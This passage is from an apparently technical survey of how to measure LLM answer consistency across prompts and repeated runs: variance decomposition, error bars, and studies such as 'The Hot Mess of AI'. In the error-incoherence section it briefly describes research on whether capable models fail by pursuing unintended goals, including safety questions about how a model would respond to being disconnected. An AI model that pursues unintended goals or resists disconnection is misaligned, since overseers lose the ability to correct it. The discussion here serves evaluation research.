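The correction also reversed a comparison between two judges. On 50 items with six prompts and four calls, the uncorrected estimates suggested that Qwen3.6 was more sensitive to the prompt than Gemma-3 (0.025 versus 0.019). After correction, the estimates were 0.005 for Qwen3.6 and 0.018 for Gemma-3, so much of Qwen3.6's apparent sensitivity was chance variation. The reversal is well supported for those 50 items but less certain for other items, because the interval for the difference just includes zero when it accounts for the choice of items.

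A real change can disappear in the same way. When Feng and colleagues lowered Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0, its corrected prompt effect rose from 0.011 to 0.054. The uncorrected estimate was 0.055 at both temperatures because the fall in chance variation cancelled the rise in the prompt effect.

### Measures that change with the number of answers

The table shows the average value of four measures for a model that answers a yes-or-no question like a fair coin.

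| Measure | 2 answers | 4 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode share | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Answer variance | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.45 | 0.475 | 0.50 |
| Pairwise agreement | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A mode share of 0.69 from four answers may therefore mean that the model is guessing. Small samples also make differences between models look smaller. With two answers, a model that gives its usual answer 90% of the time has an average mode share of 0.91, only 0.16 above that of a coin flip, although the true difference is 0.40.

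Mode share, entropy and answer variance approach a true value as the number of answers grows. Measures of whether *every* wording succeeds, or whether *any* two results differ, have no such value unless their definition includes the number of wordings. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses one measure of each kind. Its "reliable capability" is the share of questions that a model gets right in every wording, and its "non-determinism rate" is the share on which at least two wordings produce different labels, such as correct and incorrect.

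Adding wordings makes a model less likely to get every one right. A model with an independent 90% chance of being right on each wording gets all of five right 59% of the time and all of ten right 35% of the time. The chance that at least two results differ rises from 41% to 65%, while pairwise agreement stays at 0.82. In practice, results for the same question tend to be correlated, which slows these changes but doesn't reverse them.

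Faghih and colleagues found conflicting results on up to 47% of questions. Their filters removed paraphrases that were too close to the original or might have changed its meaning, so the number of wordings could differ from question to question. Questions that kept more paraphrases had more chances to produce a conflict. The 47% is therefore not comparable with a figure from a study that used two wordings or fifty.

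*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models gave more distinct answers as paraphrases were added to the original question, up to five. This is evidence that wording matters, but adding a wording can never reduce the number of distinct answers, so the size of the increase means little without the number of wordings.

Evaluators can make such measures comparable by averaging over random subsets of wordings of equal size. For example, if a model gets nine out of ten wordings right, it gets all of a random five right half the time. That 50% can be compared with a score from a study that used five wordings.

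### Adding repeats after seeing the answers

It seems sensible to spend spare runs on the questions where a model's results vary most. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluations need a theory of capability, proposes a two-step way to do this for accuracy. The evaluator first runs every question a few times to estimate the standard deviation of its results, then divides the remaining runs in proportion to those estimates, a method called Neyman allocation. A question that the model gets right half the time would receive five runs for every three on a question that it gets right 90% of the time. The weakness is that the first few runs can give a poor estimate. Three runs of the 90% question give identical results 73% of the time, and the estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the question gets no more runs.

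Deciding whether to add repeats after seeing the first answers can cause a large bias in a self-consistency index. Suppose an evaluator runs a yes-or-no question twice, stops if the answers match, and otherwise runs it twice more and scores all four answers. If the model answers yes or no at random with equal probability, its average pairwise agreement under this rule is 0.71, although the true value is 0.50. The average is too high because the extra runs raise the initial scores of 0, while the initial scores of 1 are never retested. The evaluator can avoid this bias by fixing the number of repeats in advance or computing the index from the first two runs only.

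Sometimes an evaluator needs to know only which answer is most common, not how common it is. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for this that remains valid however often the evaluator looks at the results. Before sampling, the evaluator names a candidate answer and a tolerated error rate, such as 5%. The rule certifies the candidate once its lead over the runner-up is large enough and a lower limit on its probability exceeds an upper limit on the probability of any answer that has not yet appeared. The second condition matters for free text, where the list of possible answers is unknown. When the candidate is reasonably common, the number of runs needed grows roughly with the inverse square of its lead, so halving the lead requires about four times as many runs. Certification concerns only which answer the model gives most often, not whether that answer is correct.

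### Error bars for questions

Error bars should be calculated from one score per question, because the 190 pairs formed by twenty answers to the same question are far from independent. The model described earlier agrees with itself perfectly on 80 of 100 questions and never on the other 20, so its average agreement is 0.8. Treating all 19,000 pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.003, while using the 100 question scores gives 0.04.

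The bootstrap is a simple way to calculate an interval for the index. From a set of 100 questions, the evaluator draws 100 with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, keeps every answer to each one, and recalculates the index. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results forms an approximate 95% interval. Resampling individual answers instead would introduce an error, because an answer could be paired with its own copy, which always matches.

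This interval applies to a wider population of similar questions, so it is too wide for someone who cares only about these 100. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST AI 800-3) draws the same distinction for accuracy. It defines *benchmark accuracy* as performance on a fixed set of questions and *generalized accuracy* as performance on all similar questions.

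NIST recommends that evaluators state whether they are estimating benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy, adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. According to its *New Report*, a web summary of the work, the usual standard error (the standard deviation over questions divided by the square root of their number) is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. More trials per question can narrow the interval for generalized accuracy. A generalized linear mixed model, a regression that treats each question's difficulty as a random draw, narrows it further but needs more assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check.

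Such a statistical model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of language models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks in the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, but their results on a given question were more consistent for word problems about a small table than for judging whether an argument is valid.

The opposite mistake is to rerun the same questions several times and report only the spread between runs. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), one model always gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another always gets 52. The spread between runs is zero, but a new set of 100 questions would typically move either score by about five, so the lead of two is weak evidence that the second model is better.

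Wang also finds that comparisons become much more precise when both models answer the same questions and the analysis uses the difference between their scores on each one. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two models tested separately must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant. Comparing them question by question lowers this to 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Repeats help so much because, in most of Wang's comparisons, chance variation between runs contributes more to the error than the choice of questions.

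Even for a fixed set of questions, running each one once doesn't show how much a model's results vary between runs. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an evaluator who wants the average success rate over 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If the model's results never vary within a task, one run per task gives the exact answer, but the evaluator can't know this. By the paper's limiting formula, a valid 95% interval must therefore still be at least about one percentage point wide on average.

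They propose choosing 220 tasks at random, before seeing any results, and running each a second time. If few of the pairs disagree, the unobserved runs cannot change the score much, which justifies a narrower interval. In tests on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, this gave narrower intervals on average than 1,100 runs chosen at random for 15 of 16 model configurations. The median reduction in width was 30.6%. Repeating a quarter of the tasks can therefore measure same-wording agreement and make the accuracy estimate more precise.

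### Error bars for shared templates

If all the questions share the same templates, resampling questions does not capture the uncertainty from the choice of templates. In the running example, cross-wording agreement ranges from 0.37 to 0.75 depending on which wording is left out. Adding more questions with the same four templates would reduce this uncertainty only to the extent that the templates affect each question differently.

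Generalizability theory deals with questions and templates together, in two stages. A *generalizability study* runs many combinations of conditions and estimates how much variance each source contributes. A *decision study* then predicts the error of other designs by dividing each variance by the number of conditions that the design averages over. For the average score of one model on *N* questions, with *V* shared templates and *R* repeats, a simple version is

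variance of the average = question/N + template/V + (question × template)/(NV) + repeat/(NVR)

where each name stands for the variance from that source. The template term does not contain *N*. Suppose the four variances are 0.09, 0.0009, 0.04 and 0.05. With 10,000 questions and one template, the standard error is 0.030, nearly all of it from the template. With 1,000 questions and ten templates, which costs the same number of runs, it is 0.014.

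Messing shows that collecting more data can make confidence intervals less reliable if they ignore variation between judges and prompts. He used data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, and checked whether intervals based on one judge model and one prompt contained the average over three judges and five prompts. With 100 comparisons, the nominal 95% intervals performed reasonably well. With 2,000, only 78% of them contained the average, because the extra data had narrowed them around the result for one judge and prompt. Intervals that accounted for variation between judges and prompts contained the average at least 95% of the time.

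Differences between judges can limit reliability in a way that more questions cannot fix. Anand applied generalizability theory to 350,000 judgements and measured reliability as the share of variance in average scores that reflects real differences between systems. On the chat benchmark MT-Bench, with its own scoring instructions, reaching a reliability of 0.75 took 77 items with one judge or 30 items with two. One judge could not reach 0.80 with any number of items, because some judges favour some systems. The same algebra applies to templates. If some models do better under a particular template, a comparison that uses only that template has an error that more questions cannot remove.

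### Messing's variance shares and budgets

Messing's full model adds terms for temperature and language model to the terms for item and prompt variant. It also includes five two-way interactions, an error term for each combination of conditions, and noise between repeats.

His safety data come from AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether responses cross safety lines. Three judge models rated 141 items, each a prompt with a response from one of four models. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating, and differences in how judges rated particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Differences between items within a hazard category accounted for 20.8%. The prompt alone accounted for less than 0.5%, but its interaction with the judge accounted for 12.4%, so the wording affected different judges differently.

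On MMLU, where an answer key replaced the judges, the pattern was different. Differences between questions within a subject category contributed 72.2% of the variance, the interaction of question and model 10.5%, differences between categories 7.7%, the choice of model 6.7%, and all the prompt terms together only 2.7%. Messing had excluded a fifth prompt, for which many replies were cut off because it did not tell models to answer with a letter. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%.

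These shares describe the variance of an average, after the division in the formula above, not the variance of single answers. On AILuminate, noise between repeats is large for individual items but accounts for less than 0.5% of the average's variance. A small share for prompts or repeats therefore isn't evidence that a model gives the same answer each time, and it is consistent with the much larger prompt effects that *Brittlebench* found in individual results.

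In the safety data and in a study of political ideology, conventional standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than Messing's corrected ones, so the corrected intervals were roughly two to three times as wide. The corrected intervals account for judges and temperatures that he did not test, which makes them too wide for someone who will always use the same panel of judges. In simulations of that case, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value 99% to 100% of the time.

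A decision study can also show where more runs would help. For AILuminate, Messing started from a design with 141 items, one prompt and one judge. Using three prompts and three judges would cut the standard error by 49% but cost nine times as much. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the starting design but cut the error by only a further 5%.

On MMLU, he simulated three ways to allocate the same budget: a plan guided by the decision study, one prompt with three runs of every question, and one prompt with a single run of each question. The three-run plan had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the guided plan. The single-run plan stopped improving when it ran out of questions, while the guided plan added new prompts and, at larger budgets, reached about half the error. Repeats were a poor use of the budget in both studies because the target was an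 average score. An evaluator who wants a self-consistency index still needs at least two runs of some prompt wordings.

Messing recommends a small pilot that varies every factor that will vary in use, because the shares differ so much between tasks. His guided plan for MMLU began with a 30-question pilot.

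## How variance relates to correctness

An evaluator can calculate answer variance without knowing which answer is right. With an answer key, the evaluator can also split the model's error into this variance and a bias term, which measures how far the model leans towards wrong answers.

### Splitting the error

We can write each answer as a list of numbers, with a 1 for its class and a 0 for every other class. In the running example, A is (1, 0, 0) and B is (0, 1, 0). The squared error of an answer is the sum of the squared differences between its list and the list for the right answer. This is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one, because a wrong answer's list is off by 1 in two entries. A model with accuracy *a* therefore has an expected squared error of 2(1 − *a*).

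Now take one class *k*. Let *xₖ* be its entry in a randomly chosen answer and *tₖ* its entry in the right answer. The average of *xₖ* is the class share *pₖ*, and because *xₖ* is always 0 or 1, its variance is *pₖ*(1 − *pₖ*). The average squared distance of any quantity from a fixed point is the squared distance of its mean from that point plus its variance, so

average of (xₖ − tₖ)² = (pₖ − tₖ)² + pₖ(1 − pₖ)

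The shares add up to 1, so summing over the classes gives

2(1 − a) = Σ (pₖ − tₖ)² + (1 − Σ pₖ²)

The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the answer variance. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) gives this identity as one of several ways to split a model's error.

| Right answer | Accuracy | Squared error | Squared bias | Answer variance | Variance as share of error |
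|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.155 | 0.445 | 74% |
| B | 0.25 | 1.50 | 1.055 | 0.445 | 30% |
| C | 0.05 | 1.90 | 1.455 | 0.445 | 23% |

Every row has the same twenty answers, so the variance is the same throughout and only the bias depends on the answer key. The earlier split of the variance still applies, so if A is right, the error of 0.60 consists of 0.155 from bias, 0.205 from differences between wordings and 0.24 from chance.

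Suppose we pick one of the model's wrong answers at random and ask the question again in a randomly chosen wording. The new answer scores 1 if it is right, 0.5 if it is wrong in a different way, and 0 if it is the same wrong answer. The average score equals the variance's share of the error, shown in the last column. If A is right, the new answer is right 70% of the time and wrong in a different way 8.3% of the time, which gives 0.70 + 0.04 = 0.74. A high share means that asking again would often fix a mistake.

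### The agreement that each accuracy allows

With two possible answers, two runs match if both are right or both are wrong. Pairwise agreement at accuracy *a* is then *a*² + (1 − *a*)², or 1 − 2*a*(1 − *a*). Accuracies of 90% and 10% both give 0.82.

With more options, agreement also depends on how the wrong answers are spread. Agreement is highest when all the wrong answers are the same, which gives the two-option formula. It is lowest when the wrong answers are spread evenly over the *m* − 1 wrong options, which gives *a*² + (1 − *a*)²/(*m* − 1). For open-ended questions, where wrong answers may never repeat, the lower limit approaches *a*².

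| Accuracy on one question | Two options | Four options | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.81 to 0.82 | 0.81 to 0.82 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.52 to 0.58 | 0.49 to 0.58 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 to 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.25 to 0.63 | 0.06 to 0.63 |
| 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.28 to 0.82 | 0.01 to 0.82 |

An accurate model must give consistent answers, but an inaccurate one can be consistent or inconsistent. The table can also be read from agreement to accuracy. An agreement of 0.82 on one question means that accuracy is either at least 0.90 or at most 0.10. High agreement therefore rules out middling accuracy but doesn't show whether accuracy is high or low.

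Averages over many questions are even less informative. A model can always be right on some questions and always give the same wrong answer on the rest, so average agreement can be 1 at any average accuracy. The lower limits don't change, so a model that averages 50% on four-option questions could have an average agreement anywhere from 0.33 to 1.

These limits apply to answers pooled across all wordings. Cross-wording agreement can be lower. For example, if a model is always right under one of two wordings and always wrong under the other, its accuracy is 0.5 and its cross-wording agreement is 0.

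### Is there a trade-off?

At a fixed accuracy *a*, squared bias and variance add up to 2(1 − *a*), so when one falls, the other rises by the same amount. Suppose a model guesses evenly among four options. Its accuracy is 0.25, and its squared bias and variance are both 0.75. If it becomes more consistent by giving the same wrong option every time it is wrong, its variance halves to 0.375 and its squared bias rises to 1.125, while its accuracy stays at 0.25.

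Accuracy isn't fixed in practice, and a better model can have both less bias and less variance. The bias-variance trade-off in statistics textbooks concerns choosing a model before training, with variance measured across retrainings on different data or with different random seeds. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one trained model and vary its prompt and its random draws, as a self-consistency index does. In that setting, reducing variance does not necessarily increase bias.

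A majority vote over enough runs removes almost all the variance, but it improves accuracy only if the most common answer is right. In the running example, it raises accuracy from 0.70 to 1 if A is right and lowers it from 0.25 to 0 if B is right.

An older decomposition by Domingos, which Hägele and colleagues also describe, shows this directly. It counts each answer as right or wrong. Bias is 0 if the most common answer is right and 1 if it is wrong, and variance is one minus the mode share, which Nowak calls self-consistency error. If A is right, the error rate of 0.30 is all variance. If B is right, the error rate is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, because some of the answers that differ from A are B. Variance therefore raises the error rate when the most common answer is right and can lower it when that answer is wrong. Since its effect changes sign from question to question, the variance terms can't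 simply be averaged over a data set, and Hägele and colleagues don't calculate a variance share from this version.

Voting gains 1 − *a* on every question in a data set where the most common answer is right and loses *a* on every question where it is wrong. Faghih and colleagues found both effects. On the maths problems of GSM8K, the majority result over all wordings was more accurate than the average wording for all 13 models, with GPT-3.5 rising from 77.3% to 82.1%. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, voting lowered accuracy for 11 of the 13, including GPT-4o, which fell from 17.4% to 16.3%. The SimpleQA losses are probably a little exaggerated, because the vote was over the labels "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", so different wrong answers were counted together.

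When the answer is a single token, lowering the temperature has a similar effect to voting. It raises accuracy on questions where the most likely answer is right. If it only changes which wrong answer the model gives, accuracy stays the same.

### Error-incoherence

Hägele and colleagues use the split to study whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing something their developers did not intend or by behaving unpredictably. They define *error-incoherence* as the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if every mistake is the same each time and 1 if all the error comes from variance.

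They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, with some extra runs on other models. The tasks were:

- multiple-choice questions from GPQA and MMLU
- SWE-bench, where a model fixes faults in software and unit tests check the result
- questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected

Each question had at least 30 samples. For GPQA and MMLU, these came from three runs with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, so the variance combines the effect of the examples with chance. On average, the squared-error formula would understate the variance by a thirtieth if the 30 samples were independent, and by a tenth if the examples caused all the variation.

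The main results use a different measure of error, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer. A model that replies with a single letter assigns zero probability to every other option, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so the researchers replace zeros with about 10⁻¹². With single-letter replies, the variance is then almost exactly proportional to one minus the mode share. In the running example, variance's share of the error would be about 100% if A is right and 40% if B is right, rather than the 74% and 30% found with squared error. The trends were similar under both measures, but percentages from the two aren't comparable.

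For the multiple-choice results in the main text, Sonnet 4 and the two OpenAI models gave a probability for each option instead of a letter. This changes what counts as variance, because a model that reports 25% for each of four options every time has no variance, and its uncertainty counts as bias.

When the researchers sorted questions by how much the models wrote while reasoning, error-incoherence rose with length on every task. Longer questions are usually harder in this sense, so the researchers also split each question's samples at the median reasoning length. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, but accuracy differed little between the halves.

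This second comparison holds the question fixed, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes the inconsistency. On some questions, a short argument may lead to only one plausible answer, while longer arguments can lead to several. A larger reasoning budget slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This also suggests that length itself is not the cause.

As Qwen3 models grew, their error-incoherence on MMLU fell for easy questions and stayed level or rose for the hardest ones, though the researchers call the latter trend noisy. Bias and variance both fell with model size, but bias fell faster on the hardest questions. Gemma 3 showed a similar rise in error-incoherence on the hardest MMLU questions, but Llama 3 did not.

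Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the fall on easy questions. When the key is wrong, a capable model would give the correct answer every time and be marked wrong every time, which counts as pure bias. Suppose 2 of 100 two-option questions have the wrong key, and the model always answers those two correctly. If it is right 99% of the time on each of the others, the variance's share is 33%. If that accuracy rises to 99.9%, the share falls to 5%, although the model has only improved. Hägele and colleagues assume for simplicity that no labels are wrong.

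They also collected 320 samples per GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged its stated probabilities over groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size. Bias did not change, because averaging probabilities, unlike a majority vote, doesn't push the result towards the most common answer.

### Criticism of the measure

The paper came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM objects to the paper's measure of incoherence and to its name. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error is tiny, but almost all of it is variance, so the model counts as highly incoherent. A broken model that gives the same output whatever the input counts as perfectly coherent.

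Both examples are correct, and the first reflects a general property. With single-letter answers and squared error, variance's share of the error on one question lies between *a* and (1 + *a*)/2. A model that is right 99% of the time on a question (*a* = 0.99) therefore has an error-incoherence of at least 0.99. This makes error-incoherence hard to interpret without the total error.

Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that the measure describes only the make-up of the errors, not their number. He accepted the point about the broken model. He considered the model with tiny bias much better to have, since any unintended goal it pursued would vary between runs. In the discussion under RobertM's post, another reply on behalf of the authors conceded that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The abstract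 of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the ICLR website uses "incoherence", while a later version of the paper uses "error-incoherence".

A commenter on the same post objected that in some games the best strategy is to play at random, so an excellent player would look incoherent. This randomness counts as error if the evaluator compares each move with one "correct" move, but it need not if the evaluator measures average winnings over many games.

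RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagreed about how model size affects coherence. RobertM argued that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments, and that the abstract emphasised the exceptions. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this depends on how the experiments are weighted, and that two of three settings showed a clear positive relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence. One of these is a survey in which a small group of people ranked AI models, organisms, famous humans and institutions. The other uses networks of at most about five million parameters that imitate an optimisation procedure. Neither is strong evidence about large language models. His narrower conclusion, that greater capability does not *consistently* make errors more coherent, fits the results better.

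### Questions without a right answer

Bias is the distance from a target, so it is undefined without one. When Hägele and colleagues removed the answer options from their safety questions, they no longer had a target, so they reported only how much the free-form replies varied, as measured with a text encoder. For the multiple-choice versions, the target was the response considered desirable for safety. Choosing a different response as the target would change the bias of the same answers but not their variance.

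The same applies to opinion surveys and requests for metaphors. An evaluator can report agreement for them, but cannot divide the error into bias and variance because no error is defined. When a question has several right answers, the evaluator can calculate bias and variance by putting all the right answers in one class, but then a model that switches between two of them appears to have no variance.

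### The same accuracy from different answers

*The Hot Mess of AI* mostly varied the random draws and the worked examples. Faghih and colleagues varied the wording of the question and kept the decoding deterministic. They tested 13 models on samples from two factual benchmarks, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases and checked whether each asked the same thing as the original. A separate entailment model also had to confirm that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. Five people judged about 1,250 of the pairs and agreed with the automatic checks on 92.4% of pairs for GSM8K and up to 98.0% for TruthfulQA.

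Average accuracy across the wordings was usually within five percentage points of accuracy on the original wording, and never more than 7.3 points away. Individual results varied much more. For up to 23% of questions, the majority label across the wordings differed from the label for the original wording.

After the vote, 23% of questions changed label for both Qwen3-0.6B on MATH-500 and Qwen3-1.7B on TruthfulQA. Every change on MATH-500 was between right and wrong. On TruthfulQA, based on the published rates, 89 of 385 questions changed label. About 22 went from right to another label and about 22 became right, so accuracy stayed at 16.9%. The other 45 moved between "incorrect" and "not attempted", so only about half of the changes involved a right answer.

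These are the two smallest models in the study. For GPT-4.1, the figure was 13.9% on SimpleQA, 9.1% on TruthfulQA, 4.9% on MATH-500 and 3.1% on GSM8K. The SimpleQA result suggests that even a fairly strong model can be unstable on questions that are hard for it. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better on these benchmarks.

The GSM8K results may reflect faulty paraphrases as much as the models' own instability. Every model scored lower on the average wording than on the original, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. If about one paraphrase in twenty changed the problem's correct answer, that would account for most of the loss, and the human judges rejected more than one in twenty. When the researchers also required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase, the share of changed labels fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 13.7%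 to 13.1% for Llama-3-8B. Faulty paraphrases thus seem to explain a good part of the strong models' instability but little of the weak models' instability.

The published GSM8K averages also allow a rough calculation of error-incoherence across wordings. Variance makes up about half of the squared error for every model, from Qwen3-0.6B (58% average accuracy) to GPT-4.1 (90%). On this benchmark, more capable models had less bias and less variance, in about equal proportion. Faulty paraphrases may raise the variance share for the strongest models, because when a model fails on only one wording of a question, nearly all of its error is variance.

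### Right on some wording, right on every wording

Faghih and colleagues also report how often a model is right on at least one wording of a question and how often it is right on all of them.

| Benchmark and model | Original wording | At least one wording | Every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 81.8% | 87.6% | 69.8% |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
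| TruthfulQA, Qwen3-4B | 35.7% | 63.0% | 16.9% |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 49.2% | 25.0% |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | 19.8% | 31.0% | 7.6% |

The gap between the last two columns tends to be widest for models of moderate accuracy. Both columns depend on the number of wordings, as the previous section explained, so they don't describe a model unless that number is also given.

The table leaves out the maths benchmarks because the paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for the share of questions answered correctly on every wording. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, the figures are 70.0% and 87.2%. The lower one fits the other results better. GPT-4.1 was right on at least one wording for 96.5% of questions, so the higher figure would leave only 9% with mixed results, but the reported variance in correctness (0.08, where the maximum is 0.5) requires at least 15%. Even 70.0% may understate the model's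 ability, because a single faulty paraphrase among about eight can make it fail a question.

Faghih and colleagues interpret a right answer to even one wording of a question as a sign that the model has the knowledge but can't always retrieve it. They argue that a lucky guess is very unlikely when the answer is free text. This argument is convincing when the possible answers are numerous and equally plausible, but less so when a model has narrowed them down to a few names or dates. A model with an independent 10% chance of being right on each of nine wordings would get at least one right 61% of the time. It would be odd to say that this model knows the answer when it is wrong 90% of the time.

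They tested the idea by telling models to paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it. Six of seven models then gave more right answers, but this is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because several also attempted more questions. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% of questions, and its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%.

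Grading errors are a bigger concern for accuracy on every wording than for the comparison of majority labels. For the two factual benchmarks, four models graded each reply, and a label counted only if at least three of them agreed, including both OpenAI models. If each final label still had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, a model that gave the same right answer to ten wordings would appear to fail on at least one of them 18% of the time, but its majority label would almost never change.

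The agreement rule probably also removed questions. The researchers sampled 511 questions from TruthfulQA, but the results cover fewer than 400 for most models and only 226 for one reasoning model. If the graders disagreed mainly about vague or borderline replies, the remaining questions may make the models look more stable than they are. The maths benchmarks avoid most of this problem because a program can compare the final answers.

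## Whether the index rewards confidently wrong answers

A self-consistency index gives a repeated wrong answer the same score as a repeated right one. This follows from two premises:

1. An evaluator calculates the index from the model's outputs, without an answer key.
2. Changing the answer key doesn't change the outputs.

The index therefore has the same value whichever answer is right. In the running example, cross-wording agreement is 0.49 whether the right answer is A, B or C, while accuracy would be 0.70, 0.25 or 0.05 respectively. The same holds for mode share, entropy and POSIX.

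The index does not measure correctness, so choosing a model by the index alone can mean choosing the worse one. On a yes-or-no question, a model that is right 60% of the time has a pairwise agreement of 0.52, while a model that is always wrong has an agreement of 1.

The argument doesn't settle whether agreement is correlated with accuracy in practice. If wrong answers usually vary more across prompts than right ones, high agreement is evidence that an answer is right.

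### Three meanings of "confident"

Agreement measures confidence only in the sense that a model repeats an answer. It doesn't measure the confidence the model states, in words or as a percentage, or the probability it gives the answer's tokens.

Greedy decoding repeats even an answer that is barely more likely than its rival. But when a model reasons before answering, runs can disagree even though the answer's tokens have a probability near 1 in every run, because the model has usually settled on an answer before writing it down. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites work by Bahuguna in which answers that differed from the majority had a median margin of 20.52 nats, about as large as for answers in the majority. If the margin is over the next most likely token, the chosen token was roughly 800 million times as likely. In Althoubi's own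 tests of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a high answer probability went with right answers when the reasoning mode was off and with wrong answers when it was on.

A model that always declines to answer is consistent without being confident in anything. It gets a perfect score if the evaluator treats all refusals as the same answer. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) instead counts an answer as matching nothing if its program can't read it, so this model would presumably score 0.

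### Errors that repeat on every run

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, give the standard definition of a self-consistent error. They ask a question once with greedy decoding and 15 more times at temperature 0.5, then use an entailment model to compare the answers' meanings. The greedy answer is a self-consistent error if it is wrong and all 15 samples mean the same thing. This test is strict. A wrong answer that a model gives 95% of the time would appear in all 15 samples only 46% of the time, so some errors that the paper calls inconsistent are almost as steady as the self-consistent ones.

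Tan and colleagues tested how well several methods detect such errors. One was semantic entropy, introduced by Kuhn and colleagues, which groups answers by meaning and measures the entropy across the groups. A detector based on it flags high-entropy answers as likely errors. Tan and colleagues scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5.

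| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36 to 0.54 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53 to 0.75 | 0.67 to 0.85 |
| Probe trained on the same data set | 0.75 to 0.86 | 0.86 to 0.96 |

The ranges cover four models and two question sets, SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (general knowledge). A probe is a small network trained to recognise wrong answers from a model's internal activations.

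The low scores for semantic entropy follow almost from its definition. If every sample has the same meaning, the entropy is near its minimum, so no right answer can have much lower entropy. Suppose all self-consistent errors and 80% of right answers have zero entropy. The detector then ties on 80% of comparisons and gets the rest wrong, which gives a score of 0.40 when ties count as half. Scores slightly above 0.5 are possible because the entropy calculation used 10 samples and its own estimate of the probabilities. The drop for the other two methods is more informative because neither compares answers.

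Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as model size increased, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Repeated sampling would therefore miss a larger share of errors in larger models.

At least two things besides persistent false beliefs could explain this. Larger models' answers may vary less at a given temperature, which would move some errors from the inconsistent group to the self-consistent one. Mistakes in the answer key, described in the previous section, could also keep the number level, since using a larger model doesn't remove them.

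### Whether rewording breaks a steady error

Tan and colleagues repeated one wording of each question, so the errors they found might disappear under a paraphrase. *SAC3* (2023), which proposes a way of detecting false answers, reports that comparing answers to equivalent questions can reduce persistent errors, possibly because it makes the questions less ambiguous. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls an error a "semantic illusion" if an equivalent phrasing corrects it and a "confabulation" if it recurs whatever the phrasing. Other authors, however, use "confabulation" for errors that vary at random.

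*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) provides better evidence. It analyses runs by 53 participants in a graduate course, who wrote their own prompts and sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1. Ding counts a question as confidently wrong if at least 80% of the samples agree and at most 30% are right. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, half of the questions were confidently wrong for at least one participant. More than half of those, or 28% of all questions, were confidently wrong for every participant who ran them, despite the different prompts. But only about 2.5 participants ran each question on average, and Ding notes that some questions seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer key.

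Changing the order of the answer options had a large effect. Ding tested 48 of the questions with the options in their original order and in two shuffled orders. The most common answer had the same content in all three orders for 56% of questions with GPT-4.1 and 35% with GPT-4.1-mini. Some answers that seemed firm therefore depended partly on the option's letter, so testing with paraphrases alone would have overstated how firm the models' answers were.

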